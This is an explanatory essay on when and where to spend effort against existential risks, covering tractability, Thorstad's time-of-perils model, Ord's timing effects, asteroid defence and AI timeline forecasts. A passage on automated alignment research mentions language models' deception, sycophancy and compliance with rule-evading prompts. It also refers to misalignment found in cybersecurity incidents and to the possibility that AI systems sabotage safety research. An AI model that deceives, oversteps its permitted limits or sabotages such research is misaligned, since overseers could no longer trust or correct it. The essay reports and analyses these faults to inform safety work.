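A problem can also be solvable eventually even if nobody can do useful work on it yet. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars, so a demographer who worked on the problem now would know almost nothing about what its future cities would need.

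Cotton-Barratt's model allows for cases like this. His example is sending people to other stars, which is necessarily hard and not possible soon. Work on it now would fall below the lower limit *a*, where an extra person-year has no chance of completing the solution. He therefore multiplies tractability by another factor, which reflects whether success is at all plausible at the current stage and can be close to zero.

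Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng with a different Mars comparison, in which people are already investing heavily in a plan to move humanity there but nobody has considered what the settlers will breathe. His point is that companies are trying to build the AI that would create the danger, whereas nobody is filling Mars with people. Forecasters also expect advanced AI much sooner than they did when Ng spoke in 2015, so even if Ng's comparison was fair then, it is much less so now.

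Russell's answer shows that the problem may arrive, but not that work done today will help. The formula helps explain how it could. Suppose that only 10 person-years have gone into a problem whose lower limit is 100, but that people will have done 500 by the time they need a solution. An extra person-year now raises the final total to 501 and adds about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, even though it has no chance of solving the problem now. This holds only if early work is as useful as late work. If nine tenths of the early work addresses the wrong kind of AI, the gain falls to 0.002 points. Ng's objection therefore applies most to detailed research on systems that nobody can yet describe, and much less to work on faults that researchers can already study in existing systems.

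Extra work may also achieve little because the outcome is already nearly certain, even if we can't tell what it will be. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two council votes that both seem equally likely to pass or fail. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, they will follow a mayor who has already decided, but the campaigners don't know which way. Lobbying helps more in the first case. In Forethought's model, a unit of effort raises the probability *p* of a good outcome by an amount proportional to p(1−p). If we know *p* is 50%, that product is 0.25. If *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average is still 50%, but the product is 0.0475, so the same effort achieves about a fifth as much.

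Forethought thinks this matters less for human survival than for whether a surviving civilisation flourishes, because nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed. Still, two people who both put the risk from AI at 50% could reasonably disagree by a factor of five about the value of working on it.

### How much future one person can protect

The figure of 8,700 lives counted only people alive today. Many advocates of work on existential risk think it matters mostly because of later generations. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a million generations living over the next 100 million years. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that people who think the risk is high have less reason to expect those generations to exist.

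He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and humanity gains *v* only if it survives the century. The expected value of the future is:

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value.

Now let someone cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1−f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings *v* for this century and v(1−r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

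fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction gains the same amount whatever the starting risk. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival and protects a future worth 5*v*, while halving a risk of 2% adds one point and protects a future worth 50*v*. Both gain half of *v*, and no reduction limited to this century can gain more than *v*.

Thorstad's argument does not change the figure of 8,700 present lives, and a century of human life is still worth a great deal, so the work still has value. But the argument removes most of the million generations from the estimate, and assuming that later centuries are more valuable restores only some of them. If a century's value grows in proportion to how far ahead it lies, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the square of that distance, the gain is 4.5v.

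### Temporary and lasting reductions

In the same model, an action that cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century gains f/(1−f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, a lasting cut of 10% is worth about 0.56v, slightly more than halving the risk for this century alone. If the risk is 1% per century, the same cut is worth about 11v. A stockpile of masks that expires in ten years clearly reduces risk only temporarily. Building standards that require cleaner indoor air might last much longer, but Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now can keep lowering risk for the very long time an astronomical gain requires.

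The main reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was passing through a "time of perils" in which its technology had outgrown its wisdom. If people survive it, the risk may fall to a low level and stay there. A temporary reduction in risk would then have a lasting effect, because it helps humanity reach the safe period. Thorstad calculates how much difference this makes for a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk.

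| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do almost anything to survive the danger if it lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does on the first day.

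Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will mature and become more patient and united. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a single decision-maker for all humanity would have less than seven times as many people to care about as either government has now. The argument needs a far larger increase. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about AI and engineered pathogens blame technology. Societies may also fail to spend the amount that is optimal in the model, since each country would prefer others to pay. Thorstad does not address the argument that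 advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by giving a single body the power to manage every other risk. Someone persuaded by that argument can accept his mathematics and still reject his conclusion.

Defenders don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. A person who assigns a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, still calculates an expected gain of about 16v. But the result depends almost entirely on that 10%, and there is very little evidence about risk several centuries from now.

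This doesn't directly decide between pandemics and AI, because in either version of the model, cutting this century's total risk by one percentage point is worth the same whichever danger the cut comes from. The two versions differ in how such a cut compares with work whose effects last. If the perils end after two centuries and leave a risk of 0.1% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 16v, while permanently halving the later risk would gain about 640v. A project with a one in forty chance of halving the later risk would therefore be worth as much as the certain 10% cut, but only if its founders could affect what happens two hundred years after they began.

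## Choosing between building capacity and working on the risk itself

A year of work on a distant risk may be worth much more in one decade than in another. A biologist who expects the worst pandemics in thirty years could start work on them today, or she could first train, recruit others or find out which pathogens matter most. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described five effects that bear on this choice. One favours delaying direct work, and the other four favour doing certain kinds of work early.

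### Ord's five effects

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*: the further off a threat is, the less people know about how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. The researcher in Ord's example, who spends a decade trying to make AI safer, may find that others would have done the work anyway, that another risk was greater, or that regulating AI research would have helped more. Even modest doubts like these multiply, so if she has a 50% chance each of having picked the right risk and the right approach, and a 40% chance that nobody else would have done the work, her work has only a tenth of its apparent value.

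*Course setting* is work that changes the direction of later efforts. Suppose 100 people plan to spend 20 years on a risk, and a study shows they should specialise in something else. If the study appears after two years, it redirects 1,800 person-years of work, compared with only 500 if it appears after fifteen.

*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or better time management. People who make these gains early have longer to use them. Organisations can improve in the same way, and Ord thinks making them less likely to collapse is especially important.

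*Growth* increases the amount of work available later. Invested money can grow, but a movement can grow faster because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thinks an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. At 15% growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 33 years. Growth slows once most of the people who are easy to interest have joined, and growing too quickly can change a movement's values or make it fall apart.

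The last effect is *serial depth*, the number of stages that must follow one another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't put up the tenth storey before the ninth. A research programme with five such stages of three years each must start at least fifteen years before anyone needs the result. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit compared with the danger of starting on the wrong problem.

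### Capacity first, most direct work later

Ord concluded that people should put more effort into building capacity over the following decade and leave more of the direct work to later decades. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He expected the best career advice to change as the risk came closer: first building the movement and setting its course, then gaining flexible resources, and finally doing specialist technical work.

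Ord thought these differences could be very large. Specific research in 2014 might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable. If both figures use later direct work as the benchmark, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would be worth about a hundred hours of specific research that year. Ord presented the figures as plausible guesses, without data. He hoped others would build quantitative models, which Cotton-Barratt began to do the following year.

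Ord also allowed exceptions for some early research, which may be needed to learn whether a risk is credible, to make the subject respectable in universities, or to give donors and recruits something concrete to support. He thought such research was worth doing early, though, because of its effect on growth and direction.

His argument is weaker for risks that are already present. The EA Forum topic page on timing points out that only people alive now can deal with near-term risks, whereas future people can help with later ones. If a dangerous pandemic could begin next year, a larger and wiser movement in 2050 would come too late to protect anyone from it.

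### Asteroids: survey first, then deflect

Planetary defence, the effort to protect Earth from asteroids, follows an order much like the one Ord recommends. The National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), a plan for American planetary science, puts finding the objects first and learning their composition second, because composition determines which defence will work. Astronomers had found 93% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide by 2011, according to *WISE Finds Fewer Asteroids near Earth* (2011), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. But they have found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 that are more than 140 metres wide, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. NASA plans to launch a space telescope in September 2027 to look for more.

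The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) shows how hard it would be to design a defence before finding the asteroid. One method is to ram the asteroid with a spacecraft. A 10-ton spacecraft can deflect an asteroid 700 metres across in a favourable case, where it hits a dense body at 50 kilometres per second and throws out a lot of debris. If it hits a porous body at 5 kilometres per second, an unfavourable case, it can deflect only one 180 metres across, with less than a hundredth of the mass. Engineers who built the spacecraft before they knew the target could therefore make it far too weak.

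Waiting also makes an asteroid harder to deflect, because the effect of a push builds up over time. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, the asteroid will be about 15,000 kilometres off its old course after ten years, enough to miss Earth. With twenty years to go, about half that change in speed would be enough. The National Research Council estimated what could be done with different warning times.

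| Warning time | Method | Largest asteroid deflected, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | Ten 10-ton spacecraft hit it 30 years before impact | 750 metres |
| 40 years | One spacecraft pulls it by gravity for a decade | 100 metres |
| 10 years | A crash programme launches ten spacecraft within 4 or 5 years | 500 metres |
| 1 to 2 years | One spacecraft launches within six months of discovery | 100 metres |

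Simulations support the general pattern. *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Greenstreet, 2019) describes a project that calculated the push needed to make each of 10,000 simulated asteroids miss Earth. The push grew as the warning time shrank, although deflection was still possible with ten years left. Some asteroids needed up to 20 times less than most, because they would pass close to a planet before the impact and its gravity would magnify any small change in their path. But the same sensitivity makes it hard to predict whether such an asteroid will hit Earth at all, so astronomers may be least sure that a deflection is needed when it would take the smallest push.

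The opportunity can also end abruptly. Astronomers once worried that the asteroid Apophis would pass through a "keyhole" about 600 metres wide in 2029, a region where Earth's gravity would put it on course for a collision in 2036. *Threat Characterization*, a paper on asteroid trajectories, estimates that changing the asteroid's speed by a millionth of a metre per second before the 2029 pass would have been enough to prevent the collision. After the pass, the change would have had to be about 20,000 times as large. An easy deflection therefore had to happen at least seven years before the possible impact. By 2010, further observations had shown that an impact was so unlikely that the National Research Council saw no need to deflect Apophis.

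Asteroid defence also involves long steps that must happen in sequence. A spacecraft that deflects an asteroid with its own gravity would take almost a decade to build and reach its target, then another decade to pull it. The asteroid would need about two more decades to drift far enough. Hiring more engineers can't shorten the drift, but engineers can do some general preparation in advance. For a nuclear deflection, the National Research Council thought that designing and testing the container and fuse beforehand might cut the delay between decision and launch by as much as a hundredfold.

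Little of this preparation is complete. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 33 minutes. Nancy Chabot, who led the mission at Johns Hopkins University, has since said that no such spacecraft is ready for a real threat, according to OKDIARIO's *Hito científico mundial*. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* notes that no known method would work on an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction. Astronomers can typically project an asteroid's orbit a century or two ahead, so surveys could still give people a long time to develop a method. Nobody can calculate the arrival of a dangerous AI or pathogen this way, so anyone who waits for a clear warning may get it too late.

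### Four years of training

Suppose a biologist can do one unit of useful work a year if she starts now, or two units a year after four years of training. If the deadline is D years away, starting now gives D units. Training first gives 2(D − 4), or nothing if the deadline arrives before she finishes. The totals are equal when D is 8.

| Deadline, in years | Units if she starts now | Units if she trains first |
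|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 15 | 22 |
| 30 | 30 | 52 |

She doesn't know the deadline, of course. Suppose it is either 5 or 15 years away, and call the chance of the early one *p*. Training costs her 3 units if the deadline is early and gains her 7 if it is late. The choices tie when:

3p = 7(1 − p)

which gives *p* = 70%. If she puts the early deadline at 60%, she should still train, even though she thinks it more likely than not that training will turn out to be a mistake.

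The eight-year break-even deadline depends on how much the training helps. If training triples her output, the deadline falls to six years, and if it raises her output by only half, the deadline rises to twelve. Nearsightedness also favours training. If direct work in the first four years is only half as useful because she aims it poorly, the break-even deadline is again six years. The risk that she will leave the field favours direct work. With a 20% chance that she leaves after four years whichever option she chose, training is better only if the deadline is more than nine years away.

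The calculation also changes if the catastrophe could happen in any year. Assume each unit of her work gives lasting protection against a pandemic that is equally likely to begin at any time in the next T years. Early work is then worth more because it protects people for longer. Total protection over the period is T²/2 if she starts now and (T − 4)² if she trains first, so training is better only if T is more than about 14 years. The biologist should therefore be more reluctant to delay work on pandemics that could start tomorrow than work on a technology that nobody will build for a decade.

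### Reasons to start some direct work early

One of several readers who replied to Ord's essay argued that a movement needs something to form around, because without people doing interesting research it would attract those who like to talk about research instead of those who want to do it. The same reader thought that concrete work teaches things that planning can't. For example, a team that samples one city's sewage for six months may discover that the main obstacle is getting permission from the water company.

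The reader also warned that people may lose interest or a movement may disband before it uses the capacity it has built, which could greatly reduce the value of growth. If a movement grows by 15% a year but has a 5% chance each year of dissolving, its expected growth is only about 9%. An hour of recruiting would then take about 52 years, instead of 33, to produce a hundred hours of expected work. Those hours are also worth little if the recruits spend them all on recruiting.

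Ord had already granted that early research can attract supporters and improve later plans. He and the reader still disagree about how much the research is worth in itself. The reader thought that somebody has to do it eventually, and that exploratory work isn't wasted if the results are public. This argument is most convincing when the work takes few resources and covers several approaches. A decade spent on one narrow approach is still vulnerable to nearsightedness. The reader added that an excellent AI researcher should probably do research and an excellent recruiter should recruit, whatever the best average split is.

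Another reader suggested that someone who joins a field while it is small does a larger share of its total work. A third replied that joining early gains nothing overall, because whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everyone else. The third reader made an exception for cases where early progress causes more people to join, since the benefit then comes from the field's growth.

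### Leaving questions to more capable successors

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the same year as Ord's essay, made a broader case for postponing some kinds of research. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the final chapter, explains that he treats a discovery as a way of learning something sooner. If mathematicians would prove a theorem in 2060 anyway, proving it in 2030 gives the world thirty extra years of knowing it. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, those years matter little, and later people or machines will probably be better at answering them. Learning how to control an advanced AI is worth far more a year before the AI arrives than a year after.

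Even on AI, Bostrom prioritized strategic analysis and capacity building, though he also listed technical safety research as worthwhile. The analysis would involve looking for what he called crucial considerations, ideas that could show that a seemingly helpful action does harm. Building capacity would include assembling a group of capable people, among them well-informed donors, who could respond when such ideas appeared.

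One member of the reading group doubted that anyone would recognise the right moment to begin technical work. The work might become possible without any obvious sign, and perhaps only after it was too late to help. The member suggested choosing a signal in advance, such as an AI passing a particular test. Another member thought the hardest questions in the book were philosophical ones about what is valuable. Philosophy is as urgent as engineering if the builders of an advanced AI need to answer those questions before they finish the AI.

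### Leaving the research to AI systems

AI systems may succeed today's researchers and be more capable than they are. If these systems will soon do the equivalent of 10,000 person-years of safety research, one more person-year of the same work today adds only 0.01% to the total. Someone who expects this could reasonably put off this research, if the systems will do it well and in time.

The best evidence for waiting comes from a study by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with prompts designed to get round a model's rules. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks without making the model much less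 capable. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the agents' results.

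The comparison was uneven because the agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while each human had to submit a method without that feedback. All ten faults also had public benchmarks already. The result therefore shows that repeated automated trials can outperform a day of expert thought when there is a score to improve, but it doesn't show that the agents had better research judgement.

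Many of the harder questions have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if the AI systems don't sabotage it. Much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether all the evidence shows that the next model is safe. AI systems might make systematic errors on these tasks that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe model. This is an argument about what could happen, not an experimental result, but a benchmark study can't rule it out.

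Developers can miss serious faults in their models. When Anthropic examined its models' behaviour in several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, it found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It then added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Automated researchers can now try to improve the scores on such tests, but people first had to learn that the fault existed.

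This suggests a different use for a human researcher's time. Suppose the 10,000 person-years of automated work are coming, and a researcher spends a year now on a test that prevents 1% of that work from going wrong. That year saves the equivalent of 100 person-years of work. In Ord's terms the test is course setting, even though designing it may involve difficult technical research.

Other work can't wait for advanced AI because it takes a long time or depends on present conditions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites reforms to slow-moving institutions and agreements to share power after highly capable AI arrives. Countries may find it easier to agree on sharing power before they know which of them will hold most of it. Some pandemic work can't wait either. An AI system might design a better pathogen sensor in an afternoon, but a city would still have to buy it,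 install it in the sewers and decide who responds to an alarm.

### The 2014 advice in hindsight

Respondents to the survey Ord relied on gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, though the most-cited researchers put that date at 2050. He therefore assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time to build capacity first.

Forecasts did not shorten steadily after that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports a later survey that put the 50% date fifty years after 2016. It also gives the 2022 Metaculus forecast of 2041 and the 2040 median of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had just moved it from 2050. Eight years after Ord wrote, these two forecasts were still close to the date he had used. Many forecasts then became much shorter, and the Metaculus median later fell to five years away. Häggström, a Swedish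 professor of mathematical statistics, writes that his forecasts began to shrink around 2019 and that by early 2023 he took seriously the possibility that the date was years away instead of decades. But in an interview with Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, Ord said that AI with general human abilities could easily be more than a decade away, though he wants people to prepare now.

If it arrives in 2031, someone who began four years of training in 2014 would still have done 26 units of work by then, compared with 17 for someone who started work at once. An hour of recruiting in 2014, growing at 15% a year, would have produced about 11 hours by 2031, compared with 38 by 2040. Building capacity in 2014 was therefore a good choice even if the forecast was nine years too late.

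The larger error would be in the schedule. A movement that built capacity until 2024 and expected a deadline between 2040 and 2050 would have planned on 16 to 26 years of direct work. If the deadline is 2031, it would have seven. A newcomer in 2026 who expects five more years should not follow the 2014 advice unchanged, because four years of training would leave her with 2 units of work instead of 5, and an hour of recruiting would only double. If she expects twelve more years, training is still better, because it would give her 16 units instead of 12.

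Ord's point about nearsightedness also seems sound. Several of the faults that automated researchers worked on in 2026 occur in chatbots that did not exist in 2014, so nobody could have tested remedies then. Early research on AI safety may still have been worth more than a tenth as much as later research, since some of it may have shaped how people later understood these faults.

Nobody appears to have measured which early field-building efforts paid off. The reading group listed six organisations working on AI risk, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute has perhaps the clearest claim to success. It influenced the founders of 80,000 Hours, and so helped move people such as Neel Nanda into AI safety. But the institute closed in 2024, before most of the direct work that Ord expected. Its history supports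 both his case for growth and the warning that organisations may not last long enough to use the capacity they build.

The growth of academic research is harder to attribute. AI safety's share of conference papers has risen sharply since 2019, but most of the safety papers checked for 2026 had no confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Early field-builders may have made the subject respectable in universities, as Ord hoped, or academics may have taken it up because chatbots became widely used and their faults became easy to study. A survey asking the researchers what first drew them to the subject would help separate these explanations.

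## Weighing an early deadline against a late one

In the training example above, a unit of work was equally useful whether the deadline came early or late. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that work aimed at an early deadline usually does more good per unit, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. An early deadline can therefore deserve more effort than a late one even if it is much less likely.

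Suppose the biologist thinks there is a 15% chance that dangerous pathogens will become easy to engineer within ten years, and a 60% chance that this will take several decades. She expects people to put 1,000 person-years into defences by the early date and 10,000 by the late one. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more person-year is proportional to the chance that a deadline is the real one, divided by the total work done before it. That gives 15/1,000 for the early date and 60/10,000 for the late one. Her year is worth 2.5 times as much spent preparing for the early date, although the late one is four times as likely.

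An early deadline limits who can help, since a risk that arrives in three years leaves little time to train anyone new. Preparations for a distant date may also be wasted if another catastrophe happens first or an unforeseen event ruins them.

### Two models of the same choice

Cotton-Barratt compared two versions of the AI safety problem: S, in which roughly human-level AI arrives between 2015 and 2035, and L, in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085. He used the following quantities, where X is either S or L.

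| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(X) | The chance that people will face problem X |
| m(X) | The chance that one more unit of work on X solves it |
| v(X) | The expected value of one more unit of work on X |
| n(X) | How relevant a unit of work done now will be to X, given nearsightedness |
| r(X) | All the relevant work on X, past and future, before people need a solution |
| h(X) | The work people have already done on X |

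The value of extra work is v(X) = p(X) × m(X), and logarithmic returns make m(X) proportional to n(X)/r(X). Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives the first model:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio has L on top because a larger total makes each extra unit worth less. Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios.

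| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem is worth about three times as much as one on the late problem.

This assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work people do later. The second model assumes the opposite. The work on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. Under logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same chance of success whether the total is 1,000 person-years or 100,000, so the date of the deadline no longer matters. What matters is how much one unit adds to the work already done, in percentage terms:

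v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens to a unit of work after it is done. In the first model, a unit done in 2015 still counts as one unit in 2060, when there may be thousands of others. In the second, it attracts more work, so if a field grows by 15% a year, one unit from 2015 becomes about 16 by 2035 and about 540 by 2060. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between these two extremes. He also noted that growth would probably level off eventually, which would make the late problem less attractive than it looks in the second model.

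### How easily the answer flips

Changing one input can reverse either result. If r(L)/r(S) is 1.4 instead of 10, the first model gives 0.46, which favours late work. If h(L)/h(S) is 6.5 instead of 3, the second gives 1.4, which favours early work. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest.

The estimates came from a handful of people at one institute, and those for p(S)/p(L) followed a group discussion, so they weren't independent. They show that informed people disagreed a great deal. Cotton-Barratt cautiously concluded that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. He also tentatively concluded that work on the late problem should aim mainly at attracting more people, and that early scenarios probably deserved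 more attention than they were getting.

Using the average amount of work can also be misleading. Suppose the total work before an early deadline is equally likely to be 100 or 1,900 person-years. The average is 1,000, which suggests that an extra person-year is worth 1/1,000 of some fixed amount. But calculating the value in each case and then averaging gives about 1/190, roughly five times as much, because an extra year matters much more when few others work on the problem. Someone unsure how many others will join should calculate the value for each possibility before averaging.

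Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would naturally do too little work on early deadlines. If someone correctly puts the chance of an early deadline at 1%, then 99 times out of 100 it won't arrive and their work will look foolish, and few people want to spend twenty years on that. On the other hand, a large group that seems confident about an early date could lose credibility when the date passes and find it harder to get attention for later ones.

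### What forecasters expect now

Cotton-Barratt's early period runs to 2035, and several prominent forecasters now expect very capable AI before then. 80,000 Hours reports a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, and tlevin, a writer on the EA Forum, gives one by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In 2026 Ord compared his forecast with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI.

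| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI research and development becomes automated | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | AI research and development becomes fully automated | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | 50% by 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
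| Erdil | AI can do all remote work | 50% by 2045 |

These people are forecasting different events, so they disagree somewhat less than it appears. Ord's threshold is AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because efforts to make AI safe must have worked by then. Automated AI research could come years earlier. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, Ord compared a superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate who would still need experience before doing senior jobs well. He guessed that gaining this experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

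A single date also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. Ord reads the forecast as giving a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong term.

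### Hedging against an early date, and betting on it

Ord thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years, rather than hold short or long timelines, and plan for the whole range. Well-informed experts disagree, many of them are very unsure themselves, and the question will probably stay open until the events happen.

Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them. Betting means planning as if an early date were certain. He would like governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting, though he isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they all do.

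Under the logarithmic formula, the best way to split current work between an early and a late deadline depends on how much work later recruits will do. Suppose 100 people now work on a risk that has a 20% chance of an early deadline and otherwise a late one, and each person's work helps with only one of the two. If nobody else joins, the best split is 20 people on the early deadline and 80 on the late one. If later recruits will do as much work as the present group, all of it on the late deadline, the best split of the present group is 40 and 60. If the recruits will do three times as much, it is 80 and 20. In each case, the early deadline receives 20% of all present and future work. If recruits are expected to do at least four times as much as the present group, everyone now working on the risk should prepare for the early deadline.

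So this simple calculation can support something close to a bet. Ord's case for stopping short of a bet depends on slow projects that multiply other people's work, which the calculation leaves out. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord thinks the result is thousands of times what he could have achieved alone. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance that Ord had never heard of. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord also lists doctorates, foundational research, new organisations, training students and long careers in government among activities that may take five years or more to produce results.

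Ord picked these successes after the fact, and he does not count the movements and fields that failed. But his point about timing doesn't depend on these examples. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book started now therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, a 20% loss will usually leave the ranking unchanged. Ord guesses that if an option takes five to ten years to produce results and looks best before considering AI timelines, it will still look best about half the time after considering them.

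Long projects may also keep some value if the deadline comes early. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can still use an unfinished line of research to guide future AIs that do research. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about which questions matter. This applies much more to research agendas than to something like a half-finished law degree.

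If transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later, the world may look quite different by then. Other companies may lead, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and the United States will have held two more presidential elections. Ord therefore advises people planning for late dates to avoid work that relies on present conditions, and to be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is currently in charge. He told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

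### The case for concentrating on early dates

Greenblatt accepts that the date is uncertain but still thinks most people should focus on early ones. His first argument, which Cotton-Barratt also made, is that if the danger comes later, governments and everyone else will give it far more attention. He adds that people can target their work better when preparing for an early date. If AI becomes dangerous in 2028, we can already make good guesses about which companies will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. Someone preparing for 2040 has to speculate about all of these.

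A reader who replied to Ord gave two more arguments. First, the danger is probably greater if AI arrives early, so there is more risk to remove. Second, work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI arrives late, but the reverse is often not true. For example, a test for deception in today's models may help with later models, but a training programme for schoolchildren won't help if AI arrives in 2028.

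tlevin shows how these arguments can change a career decision. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027, which would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036. If she assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, she gets seven years of work without the degree or five better years with it, and the two are equal. But tlevin thinks she should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and Greenblatt's rough answer spreads those decisions over a long period. tlevin then multiplies the share in each period by how much one person's work can affect it.

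| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Suppose her work in each period counts in proportion to that period's share. Without the multipliers, starting work at once gives her 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points by 2036. The degree gives her 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so she should take it. With the multipliers, starting at once gives her 87 points and the degree only about 60.

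The result depends on the multipliers, and there is little evidence for them. tlevin adapted them from answers to a different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving staff and says they may be totally wrong. In the calculation above, starting work is the better choice whenever the multiplier for the period before 2029 is greater than 1.2. Someone who accepts even a weak version of Greenblatt's arguments should therefore be sceptical of this degree, though a degree that doubled her effectiveness would still be the better choice with a multiplier of up to 3.

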